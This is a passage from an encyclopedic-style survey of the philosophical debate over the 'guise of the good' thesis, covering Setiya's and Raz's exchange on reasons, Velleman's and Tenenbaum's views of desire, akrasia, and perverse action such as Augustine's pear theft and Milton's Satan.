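
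Setiya's later essay, "Sympathy for the Devil" (2010), contains a more direct objection, which depends on distinguishing two senses of "reason". A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action. An explanatory reason helps to explain why someone acted, whether or not it counts in favour of anything. Setiya focuses on explanatory reasons that the agent herself acts on. As Kirwin notes, a bad night's sleep may explain why a woman snaps at her colleagues, but it is her reason only if she acts on it, for instance by taking a nap.

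Setiya's argument is roughly that to act for a reason, an agent must be able to answer Anscombe's question "Why?", and that believing something of the form "I am doing this because *p*" is enough for this. That is a belief about what explains her action. Everyone agrees that an explanation of somebody else's action doesn't have to justify it, since people obviously act for bad reasons. Setiya thinks the same is true of one's own actions. In a passage Kirwin quotes, he writes that the belief's being in the first person "cannot alter its logical powers". So an agent can know why she is acting without believing that anything counts in favour of it, and requiring her also to see some good in the action is superfluous.

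If Setiya is right, Raz conflates two senses of "reason" in his three propositions. People who act with a purpose may always act for an explanatory reason, and normative reasons may always have to do with value. But these claims imply nothing about what agents believe unless the reasons they act on must also seem normative to them.

Setiya illustrates this with a man who runs out of a burning house in his underwear. Someone asks why he is running, and he says that the house is on fire. But his family is still inside, and the questioner objects that the fire is therefore a reason to go upstairs and rescue them. The man agrees, and says that the danger is no reason for him to flee but is still the reason he is fleeing.

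The example is strange, because the danger to the man's own life seems to count for something, even if his family's lives count for more. Kirwin replies that the example needs only a man who sincerely thinks the danger counts for nothing. Setiya's case of the smoker is easier to recognise. A man who has decided to quit at midnight smokes a whole pack that evening because he won't be able to smoke tomorrow. He knows that he won't enjoy it, and that being unable to smoke tomorrow doesn't count in favour of smoking the pack, even though that is why he is smoking it.

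Like Boyle and Lavin, Setiya doesn't expect single cases to settle whether the guise of the good is true. A defender of the view could say that the smoker wants a sense of occasion, or is giving himself a last bit of freedom. Setiya relies on the general argument and uses the cases to show what it would be like for its conclusion to be true.

Setiya also attacks one of the main attractions of the thesis, that it seems to explain why actions make sense. Suppose that a woman is drinking coffee because she loves Sophocles. This is baffling, and stays just as baffling if we learn that she considers her love of Sophocles a good reason to drink coffee. Kirwin agrees that an observer would be baffled, but argues that if the woman really believed this and could say why, she would find her own action intelligible, even if nobody else did. *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good* replies that the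 objection has force only because defenders of the thesis have spelled out so little of their theory of what makes an action intelligible.

Setiya's own view, as Kirwin reads it, sets no limit in principle on what someone could take as an explanatory reason. A person could then act intentionally on a reason that links Sophocles to coffee without seeing any connection between them. Kirwin doubts that such a reason would explain anything.

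### Jill's inheritance

Raz agrees that anyone who acts intentionally believes some explanation of what she is doing, and that the explanation needn't persuade anyone else that she was justified. But he thinks that when someone acts with an independent intention, one of the explanations available to her must meet a further condition.

Raz's example is Jill, who has killed Jim. Three explanations may all be true: she was jealous of him, she felt a sudden rush of rage, and she did it to inherit his money. According to Raz, only the inheritance explains why she *decided* to kill him and did not resist the pull towards doing so. Jealousy and rage could also explain her losing control and killing him by accident. Raz thinks the inheritance can explain her decision because Jill took it to be a normative reason. He claims that Setiya cannot distinguish this explanation from the other two.

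This is not quite fair to Setiya, because his explanatory reasons are considerations on which the agent acts. Jill acted on the thought of the money, but she needn't have acted on any thought about her jealousy, even if jealousy drove her. So Setiya can apparently separate the inheritance from the other explanations without saying that she saw any good in it.

In a review of *Desire, Practical Reason, and the Good*, the 2010 collection that includes both Raz's and Setiya's essays, Schueler thinks Raz assumes what he has to prove. Schueler takes up another of Setiya's examples, an agent full of bitterness or self-hatred who acts on the ground that "It will ruin things for me". She has made a decision and has a ground for it. Raz may be right that every decision needs a ground, but it doesn't follow that the agent must see the ground as making the action worthwhile.

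Raz has a better argument, based on what Jill would do if circumstances changed. If she learned that she would never sleep well again after killing Jim, she would hesitate, and might or might not go ahead. The money therefore competes with other considerations in her deliberation, whereas the effects of alcohol, for example, would not. Raz takes this to show that Jill has a view of how the good features of the killing compare with the bad ones.

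But Setiya's smoker could pass the same test. He would probably flush the pack down the toilet if someone offered him enough money, so his reason for smoking also competes with other considerations. Either he sees some good in smoking the pack after all, as a defender will say, or a consideration can compete in someone's deliberation without seeming good to him, as a critic will say. The test can't settle which of them is right.

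Even if Raz is right that people who act with a purpose take themselves to have normative reasons, he would still have to connect reasons with value. Gregory distinguishes the guise of the good from the "guise of reasons", on which we desire to do only what we believe we have normative reason to do, and notes that Raz accepts both. Someone could accept the guise of reasons alone. If Ben says that he jumped because it was the only way to save his life, it would be odd to ask whether there was any good in *that*. That fact may already be a complete reason, to which talk of value adds nothing.

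Raz replies by changing Ben's situation. If captors were waiting below to torture and kill him, Ben would have no reason to jump. If he could save his life only by betraying his colleagues to a murderous regime, he would have a reason to save it but a stronger reason not to. To act for a reason, Ben must be able to tell such situations apart. Raz argues that Ben can do this only with some grasp of value, because we count reasons by the goods they serve. If one action would save both a life and a beautiful painting, there are two reasons for it.

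An opponent could still hold the buck-passing account, on which for something to be good is for there to be reason to pursue it. Raz rejects this account because he thinks we can establish the value of friendship or a job without first asking whether there is reason to seek them, though he doesn't claim to settle the matter. The dispute with Setiya may not depend on settling it. Kirwin points out that Setiya denies even that agents must see their reasons as supporting what they do, so replacing the guise of the good with the guise of reasons wouldn't avoid his objection.

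Boyle and Lavin offer another way to resist the sharp division between explaining and justifying. As Schueler reads their essay, the division depends on a causal theory, on which an intentional action is a bodily movement that mental states cause in the right way. Those states must include a desire to do the action, and Boyle and Lavin argue that a causal theorist cannot say what this desire is for without already relying on the idea of intentional action. They think we should explain actions by their goals instead. Schueler replies that even if they are right, an agent could have a goal and consider it worthless.

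### The comparison with Moore's paradox

In his handbook entry, *The Guise of the Good*, Tenenbaum objects to Setiya's move from other people's actions to one's own. He compares it with the philosopher G. E. Moore's puzzle about belief. Something is badly wrong with saying "It's raining outside, but I don't believe it", although both halves could be true. Other people can easily see that one of my beliefs is false or based on poor evidence, but it is much less clear that I can judge something to be so while regarding it as false or my grounds as inadequate. Similarly, an observer can explain my action by a reason she knows to be bad, but it doesn't follow that I can decide to act on a reason I regard as bad.

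The comparison exposes a gap in Setiya's argument. He is right that "I am fleeing because of the fire" doesn't entail "the fire is a reason for me to flee". But "it is raining" doesn't entail "I believe that it is raining" either, and it is still hard to assert the first while denying the second. We can't tell whether a person can be in a certain state of mind just by checking whether two statements are consistent.

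Still, the comparison with belief doesn't show that the smoker is impossible. Someone who realises that it isn't raining normally stops believing that it is, but someone who realises that there is nothing to be said for finishing a pack of cigarettes may well carry on smoking. Defenders can say that some good must still appeal to the smoker, but they need more than the analogy to show it.

Kirwin accepts Tenenbaum's point about the first person and that people like the smoker exist. She thinks we should take them at their word when they say they see no good in what they are doing. But she denies that their actions are intentional without qualification. If the man outside the burning house really thinks that the fire is no reason to flee, we will want to ask him again why he is fleeing, and he can only repeat that the house is on fire. He seems to be reporting on his own behaviour almost as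 an onlooker would. He can stop at any moment, but he doesn't experience himself as fully the author of what he does. Kirwin concludes that in exemplary cases of intentional action the agent sees some good in the action, and that the smoker falls short of these cases.

Setiya could agree that something is wrong with the smoker but deny that his *action* is defective as an action. It may be a perfectly good example of intentional action, though a poor one of wholehearted or virtuous action. Kirwin answers that the smoker lacks the sense that he himself is doing the thing, on purpose, and that this sense is part of agency itself. The whole dispute now probably depends on this point. In a footnote, Raz suggests that his position and Setiya's may be compatible. He takes Setiya to hold that people act under the guise of the good whenever they act rationally, though not always when they are irrational,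 and Raz himself regards irrational actions as deviations from the norm.

### "Birds lay eggs"

Orsi's survey, *The Guise of the Good*, mentions a form of the thesis that suits these more permissive defenders, who could read it as a generic statement like "birds lay eggs". That statement is true because laying eggs is part of how birds reproduce, even though most birds may never lay one, since males never do and many females die before they are old enough. "Birds are female" is false, although every bird that lays eggs is female. Generic statements of this kind describe the nature of a thing rather than give a rough count of cases. On the generic reading, seeing some good in what one does belongs to the nature of intentional action, even though people sometimes act intentionally without it.

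Raz's position is close to this but more demanding. He holds that the thesis is true of all fully intentional actions, and he expects to explain the exceptions as cases of reduced intentionality, confusion or deliberate defiance of the norm. He thinks a theory of action with no exceptions would be suspect, because people can deviate from any norm, including those of language and rationality. Kirwin's version is more permissive because she allows that someone who sees no good in his action may be attentive, unconfused and in control.

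On the generic reading, we still understand the exceptions by comparing them with the standard case. We would not understand what a flightless wing is if we knew nothing of wings that fly. Kirwin similarly thinks that someone who knew only of actions like the smoker's would not understand intentional action.

But on this reading, we can no longer draw conclusions about a particular agent from the general thesis. We can't conclude that an animal lays eggs just because it is a bird, or that someone sees any good in what she is doing just because she is acting intentionally. We would first have to know that hers is a standard case, which may require finding out how she sees her action. The generic thesis also doesn't limit how common the exceptions are, or how well the people in them reason about means. Kirwin allows that an alienated agent may calculate carefully and carry out each step with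 skill. The smoker can check that he has enough matches, work out how many cigarettes an hour will finish the pack by midnight, and keep to the schedule.

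## Desire as an appearance of the good and Velleman's objection

Raz's version of the thesis has trouble with Setiya's smoker, because the smoker doesn't believe there is any good in finishing the pack. But presumably he wants to finish it. If wanting something is a way of seeing it as good, a defender of the thesis can say that the smoker sees finishing the pack as good without believing that it is. David Velleman examines and rejects this idea in *The Guise of the Good* (1992). He thinks it attracts philosophers because they want to reconcile two accounts of how people come to act.

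### Two stories about looking at a watch

One of these accounts, which Velleman calls the story of motivation, explains an action by its causes. A man wants to know the time and believes he can find out by looking at his watch. The desire and the belief together cause a further desire to look at his watch. He can just do this, so he does.

The story of rational guidance is about justification. On this account, a reason for acting is a proposition that would count in favour of the action if it were true. To act for that reason, the man must grasp the proposition and act because it counts in favour of the action. Similarly, premises support a conclusion because of their content, whatever anyone feels about them, and a person who reasons well draws the conclusion because of that support.

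But nothing in the story of motivation supports looking at the watch. The man has a desire about the proposition "I know the time" and a belief that looking will make it true. Neither proposition favours looking over not looking. If he were averse to knowing the time, perhaps because he was dreading an appointment, he would avoid looking, though the two propositions would be the same. He looks because he is *for* knowing the time, and neither proposition includes that attitude.

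Velleman points out that both stories could be true of one action if each were only part of the explanation. But philosophers have usually taken each to be complete, so they have had to alter one to fit the other. Noncognitivists, in Velleman's sense, alter the story of rational guidance. They hold that "looking will tell me the time" counts as a reason to look only because believing it, together with the desire, inclines the man to look. This reverses the usual order of explanation, on which he is inclined to look because he sees a reason to.

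Donald Davidson gives a different account of motivation. His example is a cook who adds sage to a stew because he wants to improve the taste. Suppose we write down what the cook wants to be true, "I improve the taste of the stew", and add that sage will improve it. Davidson says that nothing interesting follows, because these statements leave out the cook's approval of improving the taste. He suggests that the natural way to express the desire is as an evaluation, such as "It is desirable to improve the taste of the stew".

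With that change, the cook can reason that improving the taste is desirable, that sage will improve it, and that adding sage is therefore desirable. The man with the watch can likewise reason that it would be good to know the time, and so it would be good to look. On this view, anyone who acts on a desire also acts on a favourable judgement of value, and the guise of the good follows.

### Wanting before having the concept

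A young child wants things long before she has the concept of something being worth wanting. Velleman thinks adults have to teach her that concept, and he can't see how they would do it except by disciplining desires she already has. If her desires were judgements that things are desirable, she couldn't have any until she had learned the concept.

One might reply that young children don't yet act for reasons either. But Davidson treats acting on a desire as a case of acting for a reason, so a child who acts on desires but can't yet act for reasons is a further counterexample to his view.

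Davidson has a possible reply, since he says only that an evaluation is the natural *expression* of a desire. But people can act on desires they couldn't put into words. They need not have grasped anything that justifies the action, so the account of motivation again fails to match the account of rational guidance.

The attitude version of the thesis avoids both problems by relying on direction of fit. Someone who believes the window is open treats that as a fact, while someone who wants it open treats that as something to bring about. Both have the same proposition in mind, so they must differ in their attitude toward it.

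To believe that the window is open is, in a sense, to take it as true that the window is open. Taking it as true can't consist in having a further belief that *it is true* that the window is open, because that belief would require another about its own truth, and so on without end. According to the attitude version, wanting is similar. To want the window open is to take its being open as good, which a child can do as well as an adult because it requires no separate thought that contains the concept of goodness.

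The attitude version also seems to give the man with the watch a justification he can access. The proposition that he knows the time implies nothing on its own about what to do, but it might when he takes knowing the time as something to bring about.

Defenders can also account for children's desires while keeping value in the content of desire. Orsi's survey describes Jennifer Hawkins's proposal that infants have "evaluative impressions", experiences in which a response such as grabbing an object feels as though it makes sense. On her view, an infant can be aware of value without having a concept of it.

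### What desire aims at

Velleman considers the attitude version an improvement on Davidson's, but he thinks it still fails. He accepts that wanting something involves regarding it as good, as long as "good" means only "to be brought about". He denies that regarding it this way amounts to judging that it has value.

Velleman suspects that some common phrases have misled people. When someone wants a thing, his attitude to it would be appropriate if the thing were good, so we say that he treats it as good. But a person can treat a colleague like dirt without judging that the colleague is dirt. Similarly, a man can find his dinner indigestible just by having a cramp, without having any view of the dinner.

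Velleman's main argument begins with belief. Philosophers usually explain direction of fit by asking what is at fault when an attitude and the world don't match. An expectation is at fault if it turns out false, whereas the world is at fault if an intention goes unfulfilled. Velleman objects that some mismatches involve no fault. Someone who assumes, for the sake of argument, that the trains are running on time has made no mistake if they are late. Yet she is treating their punctuality as a fact, not as something to bring about. Assuming therefore has the same direction of fit as believing, and so does fantasising.

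It follows that believing something involves more than treating it as true. Velleman finds the difference in what makes people start and stop treating it as true:

- A person in an argument *assumes* something when doing so helps to score a point or make a discovery, and drops the assumption when it no longer helps.
- A daydreamer *fantasises* about whatever is exciting or makes up for a disappointment.
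- A believer tends to accept a proposition when the evidence favours it, and to give it up when the evidence turns against it.

Philosophers sum up the last point by saying that belief aims at truth, or that truth is its constitutive aim. They need not mean that believers have this purpose in mind. Evolution may have given people a mechanism for tracking the truth, and the mechanism may often fail. Even someone who consults scripture and ignores the evidence counts as believing what he reads, if he consults it to find out what is true.

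Velleman thinks this aim is also why one belief can justify another. A shopper who believes that it is Sunday, and that the bakery closes on Sundays, has a justification for believing that the bakery is closed. Her belief that it is Sunday can support this conclusion because it is her best attempt so far to get the facts right. If she were only daydreaming that it is Sunday, she would still be treating it as true, but the daydream wouldn't justify any conclusion about the bakery.

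Desire, like belief, shares its direction of fit with other attitudes, such as wishing and hoping. Velleman calls what all three have in common "approval". If desire differed from wishing as belief differs from fantasy, a person's desires would be her attempts to get right what really is to be brought about. They could then justify her actions in much the way that her beliefs justify other beliefs, as Davidson's account requires.

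But desires don't seem to differ from wishes and hopes in this way. A woman can wish she had been born in another century, knowing that this is impossible. She can hope that her friend's plane has landed when it already seems to have landed. But in Velleman's sense, she can't *desire* what she takes to be impossible or already the case. Desire seems to differ from wishes and hopes in being limited to what could still come about. Velleman concludes that desire aims at the attainable rather than the good.

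If so, wanting something is no more a judgement of its value than imagining something is a judgement that it is true. Like a fantasy, a desire gives the person who has it no justification for acting. Velleman allows that the fact that a man wants something may well be a reason for him to get it. But the desire can move him while he is unaware of this fact, so acting on the desire isn't the same as responding to the reason.

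Velleman illustrates the argument with Anscombe's comparison between an inventory and a shopping list. An inventory records what is on the shelves, and a shopping list records what to get. He adds that people write lists of both sorts for other purposes. A stocktaker may carry a checklist of everything that *might* be on the shelves, and it would be a mistake to plan dinner from it. Someone who has bet on a lottery may list things to buy just to make the bet more exciting. Her list looks like any other shopping list, but it would give someone a reason to buy things only if she had been trying to list what she needed.

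The weakest part of this argument is the step from the claim that desire aims at the attainable to the claim that it doesn't aim at the good. Velleman calls his account of the aim of desire a hypothesis. He is probably right that people can't desire what they think impossible, but this doesn't show that their desires are insensitive to value. For example, someone who learns that their soup has gone off usually stops wanting it, even though they could still eat it.

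Velleman can reply that "usually" isn't enough. We would doubt that someone believed a proposition if he went on accepting it whatever the evidence, but we wouldn't doubt that he craved the soup if he went on craving it after hearing that it had spoiled. Velleman also appeals to Satan and to people in despair, who seem to want some things *because* they are bad.

### Tenenbaum's comparison with perception

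Tenenbaum, in *Appearances of the Good* (2007), argues that practical inquiry has the good as its formal end, just as theoretical inquiry has truth. A formal end of an activity is one we must ascribe to people simply because they are engaged in it. Someone trying to work out whether it is raining aims at the truth, whatever else she aims at, and someone trying to work out what to do similarly aims at what is good, whatever she thinks is good.

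In Tenenbaum's view, desire corresponds to perceptual appearance and intention corresponds to belief, so he doesn't claim that every desire is a judgement of value. The difference between an appearance and a judgement matters in an example from the philosopher Gary Watson, which Tenenbaum discusses in his handbook entry, *The Guise of the Good*. A squash player suffering a humiliating defeat wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racket, although he sees no value in doing so.

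Tenenbaum compares the player to someone looking at the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length have arrowheads pointing in opposite directions. One line looks longer even to people who have measured both. Hitting the opponent can likewise still appear good to the player after he has concluded that nothing about it is good. Derek Baker, a critic of the comparison, describes it as a way for defenders of the old formula to accommodate temptation. In *Akrasia and Perceptual Illusion*, Moss (2009) finds a similar comparison in Aristotle, who describes people as torn between what appears good to them through imagination and what they believe good through intellect.

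The comparison also suggests an answer to Velleman. He is right that the player's desire doesn't respond to his judgement as a belief would. But how the lines look doesn't respond to measurement either, and that appearance isn't a fantasy. Paul Boswell, in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good* (2018), gives the example of imagining that the philosopher John Rawls is standing in the doorway. Imagining this gives a person no support for believing that Rawls is there, while seeming to *see* him there gives some, though other evidence might outweigh it. Velleman therefore has to show that desires are more like fantasies than like perceptual appearances, and contrasting desire with wishing and hoping doesn't show this.

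If desires are like perceptual appearances, they may still have too little authority to make actions rational. Some philosophers accept the guise of the good because they think desires could not make actions rational unless they represented their objects favourably. *Why do Desires Rationalize Actions?* argues that this reasoning supports treating desires as beliefs rather than perceptual appearances. For someone who knows about the illusion, the look of the lines does not justify cutting two pieces of wood to different lengths. Similarly, if desires are only appearances, the agent's acceptance of them seems to be what makes it rational to act on them.

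Another attraction of the attitude version is that it distinguishes practical reasoning by more than its subject matter. On the belief version, people who work out what to do arrive at a belief about what is good, so only the subject matter makes their reasoning special. Anscombe remarked that by this standard there could be a special "mince-pie" form of reasoning, for arguments about mince pies. On the attitude version, practical reasoning can end in an intention or even in the action itself. Tenenbaum suggests that it also has its own standard of validity, so that a good practical inference preserves goodness in the way that a good theoretical inference preserves truth.

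The parallel with truth seems to work better for intention than for desire. According to Orsi's survey, Tenenbaum has suggested that it would be paradoxical to say that one desires to use eye drops but that using them is in no way good, just as it would be to say that one believes it is raining but that it isn't. But the squash player could say much the same about hitting his opponent without puzzling anyone, just as someone could say that two lines look unequal but aren't. If intention corresponds to belief, we should expect the paradox only when the player says that he is *going to* hit his opponent and that there is nothing good about it.

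Setiya, who reviewed *Appearances of the Good* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thinks the analogy can be no clearer than the slogan that belief aims at truth, and philosophers disagree about what that slogan means. It might mean only that a false belief is defective. The corresponding claim about desire would be that a desire for something bad is defective. Critics of the guise of the good can accept this, because it doesn't imply that what a person desires seems good to them.

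### Akrasia

The comparison with perception explains how people can be tempted by things they judge worthless. It doesn't yet explain akrasia, because akratic people also give in to temptation. Tenenbaum's example is a student who watches a whole season of her favourite series when she should be studying for an exam, while believing that watching it is the worse option. She acts against what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* calls her "better judgment", meaning her judgement about which option is better overall, whether or not that judgement is wise.

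Davidson presents the problem as a conflict between principles that all seem true:

- If someone wants to do one thing more than another, and believes she is free to do either, then she will do the thing she wants more if she does either intentionally.
- If she judges that it would be better to do one thing than another, then she wants to do it more.
- People sometimes intentionally do what they judge to be worse.

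Davidson tries to show that all three principles can be true together, although the principle linking judgement to desire looks like the one to give up. As Tenenbaum notes in his encyclopedia entry, Davidson concedes that people can think one thing better and yet want another more, at least as we ordinarily understand these words. But he thinks the principle also has a natural reading on which it is true.

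Davidson's solution distinguishes two kinds of judgement, which lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare state as formulas. A conditional judgement has the form "Relative to considerations C, doing A is best", and an unconditional, or all-out, judgement has the form "Doing A is best". If C includes every relevant consideration available to the agent, the conditional judgement is her all-things-considered judgement. Davidson identifies her all-out judgement with her intention.

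The student judges that, relative to everything she knows, it is best to study. But she also concludes, unconditionally, that it is best to watch the series, based only on how gripping it is and how tired she feels. The two judgements don't contradict each other, just as a doctor can think that one symptom points to measles while the test results as a whole point away from it. The student is irrational because she should have based her unconditional conclusion on everything she knew. Davidson welcomes this result, since he holds that akrasia is possible but irrational.

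Several philosophers, including Michael Bratman and David Pears, reply that akratic people often act against their all-out judgements too. The student may say without qualification that studying is best and then reach for the remote control. Davidson also leaves it unclear why anyone would make such an obvious mistake.

Tenenbaum tries to explain the mistake with a distinction he takes from Descartes. Someone who is following a geometrical proof understands why the theorem must be true. Tenenbaum calls this direct cognition. A week later she may remember only that there was a good proof. This is oblique cognition, and it leaves her able to waver. In the same way, the student knows that she has sufficient reason to study but no longer grasps the reasons themselves, while she sees the appeal of the series directly. Setiya finds this the most successful use of the analogy between practical and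 theoretical reason.

In his handbook entry, Tenenbaum adds that the student doesn't have to make an all-out *comparison* in favour of the series. She may simply conclude that watching it is good, based on an appearance she has reason to discount, much as someone might believe a rumour after hearing it discredited. On the attitude version, this conclusion isn't a belief, so she can reach it and still believe that studying is better.

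The squash player is a harder case than the student for belief versions such as Raz's if he gives in and strikes his opponent while believing there is no good in it at all.

Much depends, then, on whether someone can conclude that a thing is good without believing it. According to Setiya's review, Tenenbaum treats believing that a thing is good as the same as believing that one *ought to hold it* to be good. Since a person can believe this and still fail to hold the thing to be good, he infers that holding it good is different from believing it good. Setiya objects that we could equally treat believing that it is raining as the same as believing that one ought to believe it. The same reasoning would then show that believing it is raining is different from itself.

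### Boswell's dilemma

Even if desires are appearances of the good, such an appearance may not be enough for an action to make sense to the person who does it. Boswell illustrates this with a story that a man named Dave told on a radio programme. Dave said that he had never considered suicide and did not recall being sad at the time. Walking down a quiet street one night, he saw a car coming, and it occurred to him that he should kneel in the road and let it hit him. This seemed to him "to make perfect sense", so he knelt. The car stopped just in front of him, and the driver got out and demanded to know what he was doing. Dave had no idea, and he still had none about twenty-five years later.

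Boswell concludes that the person acting must see some *particular* kind of good in the action. It isn't enough for it to strike them as the thing to do. Dave's action would have made sense to him if he had thought that kneeling would stop the car before it reached some children farther along the road.

Boswell gives a similar answer to Setiya's example of the woman who drinks coffee because she loves Sophocles. If she thinks that drinking coffee *honours* Sophocles, she has an odd theory of honour, but we can see what she is trying to do. He treats an example of Baker's in the same way. Someone turns a knob because she feels that there is a reason to turn it, although she knows the feeling is inaccurate. That feeling doesn't make sense of her action. But if she is in a dungeon and feels that turning the knob will free her, there is some point to turning it, even though she knows the door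 is locked.

This is a problem for the attitude version, which holds that all desires present their objects as good. Kneeling appeared to Dave to be what he should do, but that didn't make it intelligible to him. A defender must therefore explain how the attitude can involve *specific* goods. Boswell considers two ways of doing this and argues that both fail.

A defender might say that different desires involve different ways of taking things, so that someone who craves a cake takes-as-tasty the cake. Boswell replies that tastiness is a property of the cake, so someone who takes the cake as tasty has a thought about the cake, and tastiness is part of that thought's content. In the same way, someone who believes that Steve is hairy attributes hairiness to Steve, and doesn't think about him in a special hairy way. Truth differs from tastiness because it is a property of propositions, not of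 the cakes and people they are about. By putting tastiness into the content of the desire, the defender has given up the attitude version.

Tenenbaum suggests that people desire things from an evaluative *perspective*. In his example, Sue throws stones at Ms. S's boat out of envy. She wants to damage the boat, and envy is the manner in which she wants to. But Boswell points out that Sue may not know she is envious and may think only that Ms. S needs to be humbled. Sue's friends could then explain her behaviour by her envy, but her envy would not make the stone-throwing intelligible to *her*. Tenenbaum could require the perspective to be conscious, but Boswell doubts that consciousness could add anything except further content.

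Defenders can reply by making a concession about the content of desire. Anscombe's desirability characterisations describe what a person wants, such as a ride that is fun or a tonic that is healthy. The attitude version could include these features in that content and still hold that taking them as good is a matter of the attitude. The man at the amusement park would want something fun, and in wanting it he would take it as good. Boswell recognises hybrid views of this general kind and allows that they can explain intelligibility as well as his own view can. On such a view, a child would need some awareness of what is fun or tasty before she could act for a reason, which is much easier to believe than that she has the concept of the desirable.

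### Velleman's alternative

Velleman agrees that acting for reasons has a constitutive aim, but he denies that the aim is the good. *The Possibility of Practical Reason* (Velleman 1996) distinguishes the formal object of an activity from its substantive object. The formal object of a hunt is the quarry, but nobody can hunt for something described only as "the quarry". A hunter has to know whether it is a fox or a deer. Similarly, nobody can play a game knowing only that the object is to win.

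If "the good" only means whatever practical reasoning aims at, it gives people nothing to look for. If it means something definite, such as pleasure, then not everyone who acts intentionally pursues it. Tenenbaum's encyclopedia entry reports that defenders answer that there is a middle position. Philip Clark, for example, argues that we understand the idea of a good life well enough to use it without equating it with something like pleasure or defining it as whatever we aim at.

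Velleman's own candidate is that agents aim to make sense to themselves. In his contribution to a *Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, he explains that he borrows the phrase "what makes sense" from theoretical inquiry, where it means what a person can explain. His proposal could sound empty too if the phrase meant "what there is reason to do". On his usage, a reason for doing something is a consideration that would help the agent explain her doing it. Suppose a woman walks into the kitchen and forgets what she came for. She will probably stop until she remembers, although nothing prevents her from opening cupboards in the meantime. On a view like Velleman's, she stops because she is inclined to do what she can understand herself as doing.

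This inclination also helps to distinguish full-blooded action from reflex. Someone who deliberately stops a cup from falling acts partly from a wish to carry out her decision, and that wish plays no part when she catches it by reflex. Because an explanation doesn't have to be flattering, a person in despair can find that it makes sense to smash the crockery without seeing any good in it. *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency* describes a further advantage that Velleman claims for his view, which is that reasons depend on a motive built into the point of view of anyone who acts, and not on what a particular person happens to like.

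Tenenbaum objects in his handbook entry that a constitutive aim must be not only something people pursue whenever they pursue anything, but also a standard, so that an action that fails to achieve it falls short in some important way. If a person could become much richer by doing something she would understand slightly less well, it is hard to see why she shouldn't do it. This difficulty doesn't arise if the constitutive aim is the good, because if the money is worth more than the lost self-understanding, then taking the money is better.

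Velleman could reply that such trades are rare. "I did it for the money" is a very familiar explanation, so a person who takes the money will usually understand herself well. Tenenbaum's objection needs a stranger case, such as an eccentric who pays people to take a drug that will leave them baffled by their own behaviour for a week. Someone might well accept the offer, and it isn't obvious that her decision would be defective as an action. Velleman can agree if the aim of self-understanding applies only to what she is doing at the time, and doesn't require her to understand herself as fully as possible over her whole life.

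## Whether anyone can act for the sake of the bad

Velleman's claim that desire doesn't aim at the good would be easier to accept if people sometimes wanted things *because* they were bad. People usually do bad things for money, for pleasure or out of weakness, and then they see some good in what they are doing. The difficult cases are the actions philosophers call perverse, where the badness of the action seems to be its whole attraction.

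Cruelty needn't be perverse in this sense. In *Perverse Reasons*, Orsi imagines a Mr. Sadik who tells people frightening, unfounded news because it will cause them pain. Mr. Sadik never considers whether causing pain is bad, so its badness doesn't move him. A perverse agent must think of the action as bad and act on that thought. Orsi calls the motivation pure if nothing else moves the agent, and impure if, for instance, she also looks forward to some pleasure. Only a pure case would be a counterexample to the guise of the good.

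### Augustine's pears

The most famous case comes from Augustine's *Confessions*, written around the year 400. Late one night in his sixteenth year, Augustine and some friends stripped a neighbour's pear tree. The pears neither looked nor tasted tempting, and Schmid, in *The Guise of the Bad in Augustine's Pear Theft*, notes that Augustine's parents had much better ones in their orchard. The boys tasted a few and threw the rest to the pigs. Augustine writes that he had no cause for doing wrong except the wrongness itself. Schmid contrasts him with Eve in the book of Genesis, who expected the forbidden fruit to taste good and make her wise.

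Augustine finds his own story hard to believe. He says we accept an explanation of a crime only when we learn what the criminal hoped to gain or was afraid of losing. A murderer may have wanted revenge, or the victim's wife or property, but nobody would believe that he killed just for the sake of killing. So Augustine suggests two motives in his own case. Breaking a law with impunity may have given him a feeble imitation of God's freedom. He also wanted his friends' approval, and was ashamed of not being shameless among them.

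Aquinas, in *De malo* ("On Evil"), uses the distinction between ends and means to reconcile the story with the scholastic formula. On his reading, Augustine stole in order to behave like his friends, have a new experience, or break a rule. Schmid reports that nearly all interpreters have followed Aquinas. The exception he knows of is Robert O'Connell, who points out that Augustine's two motives conflict. A boy who wants to prove that he answers to nobody shouldn't care so much what his friends think. Scott MacDonald replies that neither motive was sufficient alone, but Schmid thinks this underestimates how opposed they are. Schmid treats the theft as something the boys did *together*, and thinks that on this account the guise of the bad survives in some form.

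O'Connell's problem seems less serious than Schmid makes it out to be, since teenagers often defy adults to impress each other. Augustine is also sure that he would never have stolen the pears alone. If the wrongness of stealing had been enough to attract him, he wouldn't have needed company. The theft is therefore a weak counterexample to the guise of the good, although Augustine never quite settles the question.

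### The man who smashes crockery

Michael Stocker brought such cases into the modern debate with "Desiring the Bad" (1979). According to Velleman, Stocker points out that people can often desire things they consider worthless or even bad, and desire them under that description. Velleman adds that such desires are essential to some familiar moods. A playful person wants to do things he knows have no particular value, and a self-destructive person wants things he thinks of as harms. Schmid explains that, on this view, people's desires usually match their values because of education and self-discipline, not because of what a desire is.

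Velleman's most detailed example is a man in despair after a profound disappointment. The man stays at home with the shades drawn, refuses all invitations and smashes some crockery. He smashes it because doing so seems to him utterly worthless. He isn't trying to relieve his feelings, since he finds the idea of trying to feel better as absurd as any other project. If smashing things struck him as good, even if only for someone in despair, he would deliberately avoid it.

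A defender might answer that the man sees the smashing as good because it is worthless. Velleman replies that the man would then be looking for silver linings, and people who do that aren't in despair. A better answer may be that he sees the smashing as *fitting* for someone in despair. He still cares about doing what makes sense in light of his mood, and Velleman thinks he couldn't act for reasons otherwise. Anscombe also accepted "it befits a Nazi" as a desirability characterisation. For Velleman, though, an action can make sense to someone who sees no good in it.

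Velleman supports his description of the case by comparing desire with belief. Nobody can believe the proposition "I am five inches taller than I really am", because it is self-evidently false. If desire aimed at the good as belief aims at truth, nobody could desire something under the description "bad". In a note, he says he is strictly committed only to the claim that nothing in the *concept* of desire rules out perverse desires, so his argument would be unaffected even if human psychology happened to prevent people from having them.

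### Evil as Satan's good

In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, Satan responds to his defeat by crying "Evil be thou my Good". Orsi's survey uses him to test three replies to perverse cases, which it calls inclusion, exclusion and marginalisation. On the inclusion reply, Satan is an ordinary agent who is after some good. On the exclusion reply, we can understand what he does, but he doesn't do it for a reason. On the marginalisation reply, he does act for a reason, but his agency is defective.

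Anscombe counts even Milton's Satan as acting under the guise of the good, as long as he can say what is good about evil. He might condemn good as "impotent, slavish, and inglorious". He would then value evil for his "intact liberty", the freedom of a will that submits to nobody.

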